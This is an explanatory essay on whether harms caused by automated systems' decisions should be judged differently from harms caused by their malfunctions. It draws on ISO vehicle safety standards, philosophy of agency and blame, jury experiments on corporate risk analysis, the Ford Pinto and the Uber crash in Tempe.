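# Why harms from machine decisions are judged differently from harms from machine malfunctions

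## What separates a machine's decision from its malfunction

An automated system can injure someone because part of it failed, or because it worked as its makers built it and took a harmful course of action. Psychologists can study whether people judge these two kinds of harm differently, but whether they should is a question for moral philosophers and, if somebody sues, for the courts. Both questions require a clear distinction between a malfunction and a decision, which is less obvious than it seems.

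### The delivery van

Consider a driverless delivery van that hits a cyclist. The injury is the same each time, but the cause varies:

- (a) A brake line bursts.
- (b) A coding error drops the braking command, which never reaches the brakes.
- (c) The software takes the cyclist for a shadow, and the van drives on.
- (d) The software recognises the cyclist, and the van swerves into them to avoid two pedestrians.

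A machine malfunctions when a broken part or a mistake in the code makes it depart from what its makers built it to do, as with the burst line and the coding error. The swerve is a machine decision because a working system used its inputs and objectives to select a harmful course from several open to it. The van could have braked in a straight line and risked hitting the pedestrians, but its software compared the courses and ranked the swerve highest.

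The mistaken shadow is a performance shortfall, meaning harm from a system that has not broken but whose perception or judgment was not good enough for the situation. It is the hardest of the four to classify. The van did choose a course, and driving on would have been right if the road had held only a shadow. To that extent the case resembles the swerve. But the van did not consider a cyclist when it chose, so it did not trade the cyclist's safety against anyone else's. The owner also expected the van to detect cyclists, which makes the collision look like a failure.

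Whether a machine malfunctioned depends largely on how its task is described. Suppose the makers specified a camera system that detects 999 cyclists out of 1,000 at dusk. The system failed to detect the cyclist on this street, but it may still have met that specification. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) makes a related point about an anti-aircraft missile. A sound missile sometimes misses, and a miss shows a malfunction only if the missile could not have hit a target of the kind it was meant for. By that test, a single missed cyclist is little evidence of a malfunction. One would have to compare how reliably this van and others of its type detect cyclists in such light. If the whole type does badly, the fault is in the design.

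The choice of description is not neutral either. *Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) argues that robot failure is a contested category, shaped partly by researchers' methods and institutional incentives, and asks who gets to define it. The van's maker and the cyclist's lawyer would probably answer that question differently.

### How safety engineers draw the line

Carmakers have to sort these hazards before any accident happens. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides them between two standards. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) belongs to the ISO 26262 series, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The series covers both random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out, and systematic failures, which are caused by mistakes in the design or specification.

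ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), which gives guidelines for the series, explains that a fault in one component can produce an error, which can make the component fail. That failure then counts as a fault in the larger system. Different causes can lead to the same failure at the level of the vehicle. For example, a dead chip and a line of bad code could both leave a van without brakes.

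The coding error therefore clearly falls under ISO 26262. The burst brake line is the plainest breakdown of the four, but it is only at the edge of the standard because it is a hydraulic part. For hydraulic and mechanical systems, ISO offers only a framework within which engineers can consider them. This limit reflects engineering scope and is unrelated to blame.

ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that a vehicle is safe as long as it does what its designers intended, which can be false for a vehicle that steers by cameras and algorithms. ISO (2022) addressed this problem in ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards in systems free of the faults ISO 26262 deals with. These hazards arise from what ISO calls functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed, or limits of the technology,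 such as a sensor with too short a range. An insufficiency can have no effect until some feature of the situation, a "triggering condition", activates it.

One of ISO's examples resembles the mistaken shadow. An emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Nothing has broken, but the software's perception is inaccurate, and the circumstances around the sign trigger the error. The van makes the opposite error, missing a cyclist who is there.

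The swerve is harder to classify. ISO lists unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour, and a swerve that surprised the makers would fit that description. But the makers may have wanted it. ISO allows the intended functionality to include "values", such as putting pedestrians' safety ahead of avoiding monetary damage. If the van's designers had ranked two pedestrians above one cyclist, they would have made an advance trade-off, a balance between risks or costs that designers fix before any accident happens. The swerve would then carry out the specification, and engineers would have to ask whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so applying the standard here requires a moral judgment that engineering cannot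 supply.

ISO also concedes that the boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. It notes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but that they call for different measures. Engineers can guard against a faulty airbag sensor by installing two independent sensors and requiring both to agree. A second camera would not protect the cyclist if it fed the same classifier and the classifier made the same mistake. For such hazards, ISO recommends tests across many driving scenarios, long road trials and monitoring after release. Because the boundary is based on the remedies, it would be a mistake to read a theory of blame into it.

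For vehicle parts that use AI, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) reunites the categories by covering insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in one document. The older texts may also change. Comments on a working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed in March 2026, and study of a draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* began in July.

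### Whether software can malfunction at all

Floridi and colleagues would object to counting the coding error as a malfunction alongside the burst line. They start by defining an individual artefact as one that "dysfunctions" when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it fails more often than normal motors of the same model. The van with the burst line also dysfunctions, because other vans of the same model can still stop.

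When a program is designed wrongly, every copy has the same error. Suppose a programmer means to write software that multiplies two numbers, x × y, but mistakenly writes software that adds them, x + y. Every copy will add correctly, and all will be equally reliable unless the hardware fails. According to this argument, the error is in the design, and only the designer is responsible for errors of this kind.

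Floridi and colleagues also consider a different sort of malfunction, which they call misfunction. A misfunctioning artefact does its job but also produces a harmful and avoidable side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats. They deny that single copies of software can malfunction in this way either. In 2008 an update to the game EVE Online used a file name that the operating system needed for starting up, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the update had the flaw, so no copy could be called defective by comparison with a normal one. They allow at most that a whole program can misfunction by comparison with another program, actual or possible, that does the same job without the side effect. Even then they trace the problem to design or specification.

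By this argument, the van's coding error is less like the burst line and somewhat more like the swerve. Every van with the same software release would drop the braking command in the same circumstances, just as every van would swerve, so both causes lie in the design of the fleet. The two still differ because nobody meant the command to disappear. The coding error is a malfunction relative to what the van's makers intended, but not relative to the code they actually wrote. American product liability law draws a similar distinction between a manufacturing defect, which makes one unit differ from its intended design, and a design defect, which is a danger in the intended design itself.

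Some of this dispute is about words. ISO agrees that software faults stem from design or specification but still calls them faults. The claim about responsibility is more substantive. *Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) rejects two presuppositions behind it, that software engineers have complete control over what a machine does and that software is a self-contained unit. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many parties now help write and run it. Performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error.

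Floridi and colleagues anticipated a simple version of this objection. If a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, garbles a correct program, they assign the fault to the compiler and apply the same analysis to it. That works when a single component is at fault. But the van's braking command might be lost because two suppliers' components, each sound when tested alone, interact badly after an update. De Haas (2025), in a summary also titled *Can't software malfunction?*, writes that the questions of what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single clear answer. The narrower point that vans with identical code share any errors in it still holds, but the reply weakens the inference from "the software was wrong" to "the designer is to blame".

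### Three ways to describe the same van

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances that an observer can take to explain and predict a system. From the physical stance, the observer uses the language of physics. From the design stance, the observer predicts behaviour from knowledge or assumptions about the system's design. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) explains that, in Dennett's account, this means working out what beliefs and desires the system ought to have, then predicting that it will pursue its goals in light of those beliefs.

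The versions of the accident call for different stances. Physics explains the burst line: fluid escaped and the pressure fell. Explaining the coding error requires knowing what the braking module was for. The swerve seems to call for the intentional stance, in which the van saw three people, wanted to spare two of them and turned. Under the same stance, the mistake about the shadow is a false belief on which the van acted sensibly.

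These descriptions are compatible. The swerve is also a pattern of voltages and the output of a planning program. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance treats the van as if it had beliefs because doing so helps with prediction, and need not suppose that it really has them. Calling something a "machine decision" assumes even less. The system must have an objective only in the sense that a thermostat has the objective of keeping a room within a range of temperatures, and a thermostat need not desire anything.

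Datteri cautions that people can credit a robot with mental states without crediting it with rationality. A bystander might say that the van "wanted" to miss the pedestrians and still think that the want caused the swerve mechanically, by a fixed rule. Experiments that test only whether people talk about a robot's mind can miss this distinction. Mental language about a van is therefore weak evidence of perceived agency, which is how far observers see a thing as able to plan, choose and control what it does, whether or not it can.

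### Two comparisons

Research on blame and machines often mixes up two comparisons. The first is between a machine's decision and its malfunction, such as a self-driving van swerving versus its brake line bursting. The second is between a machine and a human, as when either the van or a human driver swerves. Only the first is directly relevant to whether people judge decisions and malfunctions differently.

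Suppose people rate blame out of ten. They give a human driver 8 for choosing to swerve, a self-driving van 6 for the same choice, and the van 3 when its brake line bursts. A researcher who compared the driver with the van would report that people blame machines less than humans for the same choice. Another might compare the van's two ratings and report that people blame a machine more for a choice than for a breakdown. Both would be right, and neither result follows from the other. To learn whether the gap between choice and breakdown is unique to machines, a researcher would also need ratings for a human driver whose brake line bursts. If that driver received 5, the gap would be three points for both the driver and the van.

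The experiments Datteri reviews on how people see robots need to be interpreted with the same care. Chaminade and colleagues (2012) compared kinds of opponent, recording brain activity while people played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a humanoid robot or a random number generator. Terada and colleagues (2007) compared two behaviours of one machine, a motorised wheelchair, and found that people favoured the intentional description more when it reacted to events than when it moved in a fixed cycle. This is closer to the contrast between the swerve and the burst line, but the wheelchair did not break down and the study did not measure blame.

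People can agree on how to classify all four accidents and still disagree about what the classification implies about blame. Some think the swerve deserves a kind of blame that the burst line does not, because a choice shows agency. Others hold that the van's choice belongs to the people who built it and set its objectives, so any blame for the swerve falls on them. Still others think that only the harm should count, so the cyclist's injury calls for the same response whatever caused it.

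## The view that a choice deserves blame because it shows agency

People who take this view start from how humans ordinarily blame one another, which depends on more than the damage done. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who shoots his hunting partner. If he was aiming at a bird, people generally forgive him and the legal penalties are minimal. If he was aiming at his partner, people think he deserves punishment, although the wound could be identical. Supporters of this view see a similar difference between the delivery van's swerve, which involved a choice, and its burst brake line, which did not.

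### How people arrive at blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out the steps that lead to such judgments. Under their Path Model of Blame, an observer notices an event that violates a norm and then looks for an agent, meaning a person or group, that caused it. An observer who finds no agent may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. An observer who finds one asks whether the agent brought the event about intentionally, and what they consider next depends on the answer:

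- If the agent acted intentionally, the observer considers the agent's reasons. A good reason, such as self-defence, can reduce blame to a minimum, while a selfish or vengeful one increases it.
- If the agent acted unintentionally, the observer considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and was capable of preventing it, which includes being able to foresee it. The agent gets blame only if both are true.

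People follow this order by default but skip a step when they already know the answer. To test the order, Malle and colleagues described events that violated norms and let participants ask whatever they liked before deciding who or what was to blame. Participants mostly asked about causes first, then about intention and then, if the act was intentional, about reasons. In another experiment, participants read that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident. They took longer to revise their judgment after learning Eric's reasons than after learning whether he could have prevented the injury, as one would expect if they had to go back and reconsider the act as intentional. These experiments compared kinds of human conduct and did not involve machines.

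Other psychologists doubt that blame comes at the end of such an orderly process. Alicke (2000) argues in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* that people react to a harmful event spontaneously and then review the evidence in a way that favours blame. Spellman suggests in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that the process may run in both directions and repeat. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) add in *Mental states* that people may infer what someone was thinking from how badly things turned out. Someone appalled by the cyclist's injury might decide that the van made a choice because they already want to blame it. That would be awkward for the view, which treats agency as the ground for blame.

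### The burst line and the swerve

Under the Path Model, observers begin judging both accidents the same way, because a cyclist's injury violates a norm whatever caused it. The judgments diverge when observers look for an agent. A van whose brakes failed did not choose to hit the cyclist, so observers turn to the people who made or maintained it. Unless someone deliberately cut the brake line, observers then ask whether those people had a duty to prevent the failure and were able to do so. A mechanic who skipped an inspection deserves blame, but if no inspection could have revealed the flaw, perhaps nobody does.

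After the swerve, an observer can treat the van as the agent. According to Malle and colleagues, the ordinary concept of intentional action combines desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. The van presumably has no desire to hurt the cyclist, but its software recognised the cyclist and selected the course that led to the collision. An observer who accepts this as intentional will want to know the van's reason, which was to avoid two pedestrians.

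Under the model, a choice does not always attract more blame than a breakdown. Someone who thinks it right to save two people rather than one may blame the van very little, and less than they would blame a mechanic who ignored a leaking brake line. People ask about reasons after a choice and about precautions after a breakdown. AI researchers have made less use of the branch of the model that deals with reasons. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) left out that branch when they applied the model to harms from generative AI, because their scenarios were all unintentional.

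Communities also set standards of evidence for blame and expect critics to meet them, according to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the model. For the van, that evidence would have to come from inside the software. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List discusses Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's sensor readings and internal states as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. Such a record could show whether the software had recognised the cyclist or mistaken them for a shadow.

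### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Judging an act wrong is different from wanting to punish someone for it. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) illustrates this with two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who lose control on icy roads. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other hits a young girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Their behaviour seems equally wrong, but few people would give them the same punishment.

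To separate the factors, Cushman wrote scenarios that varied whether a person believed an action would cause harm, wanted it to, and actually caused it. In one of them, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she expects the heat to burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, how much blame the person deserved and how much punishment. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained.

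| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Cushman's scenarios involved only humans, so they include neither of the comparisons that matter for machines. If people judge machines similarly, the results still support the agency view, most clearly for wrongness. The swerve and the mistake about the shadow both resemble unwanted harm, but only the swerve resembles harm that someone foresees. People should therefore judge the swerve more wrong, even though the cyclist's injury is the same, because judgments of wrongness depend so heavily on what the agent believed.

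Cushman explains the pattern by two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an action and examine the mental states behind it. In a further experiment, Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned. People blamed would-be wrongdoers like Jenny less when the victim was harmed this way than when nobody was harmed, apparently because they had traced the harm to something else. A burst brake line might clear the van of blame in the same way, by providing another cause.

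The swerve also has a mitigating feature. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge harm that is a necessary means to a greater good as worse than harm that is a side effect, largely because they see the means as more intentional. The van would have missed the pedestrians just as well if the lane had been empty, so the cyclist's injury was a side effect, and people may see it as less than fully intended.

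### Control and perceived agency

People sometimes blame others for things that nobody intended. The psychologist Bernard Weiner explained this by distinguishing controllable from uncontrollable causes. Malle and colleagues illustrate the distinction with obesity. People do not blame a person for obesity caused by an uncontrollable medical condition, but they may blame the person for not changing their diet if that would help despite the condition. Blame depends on whether the person had a reasonable alternative, whatever first caused the problem.

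A van with a burst brake line may have no alternative, while the swerving van could have braked in a straight line. Even if the software would always swerve given the same inputs, the swerve depended on how it ranked the courses, and a different ranking would have spared the cyclist but could not have repaired a brake line. Some evidence suggests that people apply a similar distinction to robots. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people blamed robots more for failing through an apparent lack of effort than through a lack of ability. That experiment compared two kinds of machine failure, which is close to comparing a choice with a breakdown but not the same.

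In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019) suggest that how responsible people hold a robot may depend more on how autonomous it seems than on how autonomous it is. They predict that people will hold a robot more responsible if it seems aware that its action is harmful, seems to understand and choose its own goals, and seems free to do otherwise. They expect robots to seem freer as their software becomes harder to predict. They also predict that people will hold a robot more responsible if it looks human. A greater capacity for harm should have the same effect, because people who see suffering look for an intentional agent behind it. The paper draws these predictions from earlier research and does not test them.

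The swerve differs from the burst brake line in awareness, goals and freedom, but not in appearance or harm, since the same van causes the same injury. If suffering alone leads people to look for an intentional agent, they may see some agency in the van whose brakes failed, which would narrow the gap between the two cases. Bigman and colleagues think people are unlikely to see robots as capable of desire, but do see them as believing that an action will have a certain outcome. That may be enough for considerable blame, because belief mattered more than desire in all three of the judgments Cushman studied.

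### Whether a machine can be an agent

Malle and colleagues hold that people blame only agents who can understand and remember norms and use them to control their behaviour, which is why people excuse infants. This account describes how people assign blame, but it does not show that the van deserves any. Supporters of the agency view need to show that a machine could meet a condition like this.

Floridi and Sanders (2004) define agency broadly in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. An agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system qualifies depends on the level of detail at which one describes it. A moral agent doesn't need free will or mental states. It is good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any of them violates it. A van that learned from its journeys could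 qualify. However, Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility, so someone could call the van's swerve evil in their sense and still deny that the van is to blame.

List's definition is stricter. It requires an intentional agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. The van arguably qualifies, since it models the road, ranks outcomes and controls the steering. List also goes further than Dennett's intentional stance requires, by treating the stance's success in predicting a system's behaviour as evidence that the system really is an agent.

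List argues that an agent is fit for responsibility only if it can also judge what is right and wrong and respond to that judgment, has the information to do so, and has control over its choice. These conditions help explain why the two accidents differ. When the brake line bursts, the software may represent the cyclist correctly and order the van to stop, but it has lost control of the result. When the van swerves, the software has both information and control, though it probably lacks the capacity for moral judgment.

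List compares machines to companies to argue that a machine could have this capacity. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody seemed to bear adequate legal responsibility. Many philosophers would hold the company itself responsible. A company can consider objections to its conduct and act on them through compliance departments and ethics committees, and List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware could not support the same capacity. Engineers might program moral constraints into a system or train it on many examples of moral decisions.

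In 2021 List conceded that existing AI did not meet these requirements. Chatbots that discuss reasons and change their answers in response have since become common, so the capacity seems less remote. A van's planning software, though, may have no way to consider an objection. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they, or people who legally represent them, are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality.

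### A system that feels nothing

The main objection is that a machine can harm people but cannot wrong them. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain. A robot that carries someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction. The person's aching arms are not a reason for it to help, because it does not care about them and has no idea what aching arms feel like. Its "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached, and it cannot question whether its objective is good. On this argument, the van's ranking of two pedestrians above one cyclist expresses neither concern for the pedestrians nor disregard for the cyclist. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue instead that robots cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering.

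Supporters can reply that blame does not depend on consciousness, since people blame companies, which have no feelings of their own. Véliz could answer that the people in a company do have feelings. List considers the similar worry that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do, and replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to them.

People's judgments also seem to follow perceived agency. Stuart and Kneer asked 513 people about a human, a group or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked causing substantial harm. Ratings of blame and wrongness were fairly similar for all three, and so were the mental states that people attributed to them. Participants were unwilling to say that the robot "knew" of the risk only in a metaphorical sense, even when given that option. But they blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it did not, the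 reverse of Cushman's finding for humans. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may be wary of excusing the humans behind the robot.

This evidence shows that perceived agency can guide blame, but people could still be wrong to let it. That depends on what blame is for. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that its purpose is to make a wrongdoer feel sorry, and if so, blaming the van is pointless. Malle and colleagues describe blame as a way of regulating behaviour, so on this view it could make sense to blame a machine that changes its behaviour when people criticise it. Most vans would change only when an engineer rewrote or retrained the software, so the criticism would have to reach the engineer.

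### Predictions about choices and breakdowns

If the agency view describes people correctly, they should blame a machine more for an unjustified harmful choice than for a breakdown that does the same damage. The gap should grow as the machine seems more aware, more independent and more able to act differently. It should shrink or reverse when people think the choice was justified. It should also be clearer in judgments of wrongness than of punishment, where the outcome matters more.

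On this view, human drivers also deserve more blame for an unjustified swerve than for a brake failure they could not have prevented, so a similar gap should appear in how people judge them. The best test would therefore hold the injury constant and vary both the cause and how much agency people see in the van. If the gap stayed the same however much agency they saw, something other than agency would have to explain it.

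## The view that a machine's choice is a choice by its makers

On this view, people at the company made the choice behind the delivery van's swerve when they decided, perhaps a year before the accident, that the software should protect two pedestrians over one cyclist. The van only carried out that decision. Supporters can agree that a harmful choice deserves a kind of blame that a burst brake line does not, and still deny that the van deserves any of it.

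### A decision with months to think

A human driver who swerves has about a second to react. Observers make allowances for that, and they can rarely be sure afterwards what the driver was thinking. The van's designers had months to simulate the accident and compare alternatives, and their emails and test reports would show what they knew. Under the Path Model of Malle and colleagues, an observer would ask about the designers' reasons if the van had swerved, but about the company's precautions if the brake line had burst. The view can therefore explain why people judge decisions and malfunctions differently without assuming the van has any agency.

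The designers' choice is still an odd sort of intentional harm, because they never knew the cyclist and probably hoped no van would ever need to swerve. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, points out that injuries caused by a company's products seem both accidental, which suggests little blame, and knowing, which suggests a lot. If one widget in a million will hurt somebody, a company that makes enough widgets knows it will hurt people. Developers of driverless cars are in this position and sometimes admit it. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) quotes Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, as saying that the company talks about "when", not "whether", its vehicles will be involved in fatal crashes.

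### The Ford Pinto

The best-known case of a company apparently trading lives for money is the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured, according to Tamura's appellate opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge later cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

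*Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) made the Ford Pinto notorious by accusing the company of selling it for seven years while knowing that hundreds of people would needlessly burn to death. Federal investigators later counted 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear-end collisions.

Much of the outrage concerned a Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with the value of the lives saved. The calculation went as follows:

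- **Cost:** an $11 modification to each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million.
- **Benefit:** 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, or about $50 million.

Contrary to what people usually suppose, the memo dealt with fires after rollovers, whereas Gray's car was hit from behind, as Viscusi (2015) explains in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. Ford prepared it because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, was considering a new rule. The 12.5 million vehicles were cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, so Ford was not using the memo to decide where to put the Pinto's tank. Viscusi attributes the $200,000 to typical court awards, but it also matches a figure NHTSA calculated in 1972.

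Accounts differ on what part the memo played in the trial. Viscusi writes that lawyers used it in court to portray Ford as callous. The law professor Gary Schwartz, in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), reported that the judge had refused to admit it as support for punitive damages. The appeal court upheld those damages on other grounds, finding evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable and could have made it safer cheaply, but went ahead. That evidence supports blaming the makers better than the memo does, because it concerns the Pinto and the danger from its tank.

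### How jurors respond to a risk analysis

The economist Viscusi suspected that juries punish companies simply for weighing lives against costs. *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) tested this by giving accident scenarios to 489 people eligible for jury service. All read about a carmaker whose faulty electrical design had caused burn deaths. In the main versions, a safer design would have cost $400 per car, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. A follow-up with 206 people tested two more versions.

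| Study | What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No analysis; it thought the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| First | Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| First | Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as NHTSA did | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel | Analysis by an engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
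| Sequel | Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The redesign would have cost $40 million, more than the company's total value for the ten lives at either the lower figure ($8 million) or the higher one ($30 million). On the standard economic account of negligence, a company that declines a precaution costing more than the harm it would prevent is not careless, let alone reckless. Yet the analysis did not protect the company, and the median award was larger when the company valued lives more highly. Viscusi suggests that the higher value of $3 million per life acted as an anchor, a number that jurors felt they had to exceed if they wanted the company to take more care.

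The experiment compared companies with one another. It did not compare a machine's decision with its malfunction, or a machine with a human. It still bears on the view's main claim, because the injury stayed the same while the amount of deliberation behind the design varied.

The increase in awards is less certain than it looks from the medians. Feigenson notes that doing an analysis did not have a statistically significant effect on the size of awards by the usual threshold. Awards were one and a half times as high with an analysis as without when measured by the geometric mean, an average less sensitive to a few enormous awards. The higher value of life raised that average by another 20%, whereas it nearly tripled the median. It is clearer that a sound analysis did not help the company. Participants were also no harsher when the safer design would have cost only $1 million per life, or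 when the company had mistakenly doubled the cost in its calculations, so they do not seem to have been judging how good the trade-off was.

Viscusi explained the results partly by hindsight. Jurors who know that somebody died may compare that death with the small cost of fixing one car, and forget that the company had to decide about a whole fleet before any accident. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the findings but questioned this explanation. In psychology, hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an outcome was after learning of it. All of Viscusi's participants knew the outcome, and the versions they read differed in the company's basis for not spending the money. He had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident more likely. MacCoun suggested the results might instead reflect a conflict between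 risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame.

That reading supports the view that people blame makers for what they were willing to accept. But Feigenson suggests that some participants may have assumed a safer car would only have reduced profits, and that others may have recognised the Pinto. If so, the experiment measured the reputation of one case, and a defendant who seemed unlike Ford might have fared better.

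### The cost of keeping a record

Companies have a reason to stop writing down trade-offs if the records get them punished. Viscusi thinks this happened at General Motors (GM), whose faulty ignition switches caused at least 13 deaths. GM told staff to avoid the word "defect", and a 315-page investigation report from 2014 contains no mention of a safety study of the switch. Viscusi concedes that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused this. But a company that avoids finding out about a danger has also made a choice, and it would receive too little blame if blame depended on written records.

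An earlier GM memo shows why the content of an analysis should matter more than whether one was done. In 1973 an engineer valued each life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Plaintiffs in a later case said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi recalculated the benefit at $7 million per life, the typical estimate among economists at the time of the trial, and got about $77 per car. The tank was worth moving, but GM's calculation did not show this because it put too low a value on each life.

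### From the Pinto to automated driving

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith applied the lesson of the Pinto to driverless cars in *The Trolley and the Pinto* (2017). In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. According to Smith's summary in *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, the article criticises how people have applied this problem to cars and proposes a version based on risk instead of harm. Programming a car to handle risk may still require value judgments, and Smith argues that these could inflame juries or the public as Ford's did.

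A van that leaves more room when it passes a cyclist may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic. Almost every pass will be safe either way, but over millions of passes the distance affects how many cyclists and how many motorists get hurt. The people a setting protects will never appear in court. Judge Frank Easterbrook made this point about an escalator's emergency stop button in a case that Viscusi quotes. Jurors could see the passenger injured by a sudden stop, but not the people who would have been hurt if the button had been harder to find.

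In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (2015), Smith considers the question of how safe automated vehicles must be before companies release them more fundamental than the question of whom they should hit. Smith also notes that automatic emergency systems sometimes detect nonexistent objects and sometimes miss real ones. Designers who reduce one kind of error often increase the other.

Suppose the van's software estimates a probability *p* that a person is ahead. Braking hard for nothing does harm *F*, since the car behind may not stop in time, and failing to brake for a person does harm *M*. Braking has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the makers treat failing to brake for a person as 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the van should brake whenever *p* exceeds 1%. If they treat it as nine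 times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. Real systems are more complicated, but their makers still have to decide how much one error matters compared with the other.

### The delay in Tempe

Uber made a trade-off of this kind in a test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was walking a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

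The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had installed its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving.

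Nothing in the car had broken. The system's failure to identify Herzberg correctly counts as a performance shortfall, and the delay before braking was a trade-off Uber had made in advance. Braking at once might not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the speed of impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the delay.

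Uber accepted a second without emergency braking in return for fewer false alarms, and relied on a human to step in during that second. Nobody at Uber chose to hit Herzberg, or ranked her below another person as the van's makers ranked the cyclist. Supporters of the view would still say that Uber made a choice, because it had decided before the car went out that whoever was in front of it during that second would bear the risk.

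### Whether makers choose what a model learns

One objection is that makers rarely decide whom to put in danger in the way the swerve suggests. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (De Freitas et al., 2021) argues that such stark dilemmas are rare in driving and of limited use to engineers and lawyers. Smith, a co-author, describes the paper's alternative as testing whether a car's behaviour is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. This objection counts against treating the swerve as typical, but less against the view itself, because settings for passing distance and braking delay also distribute risk, and cars use them on every journey.

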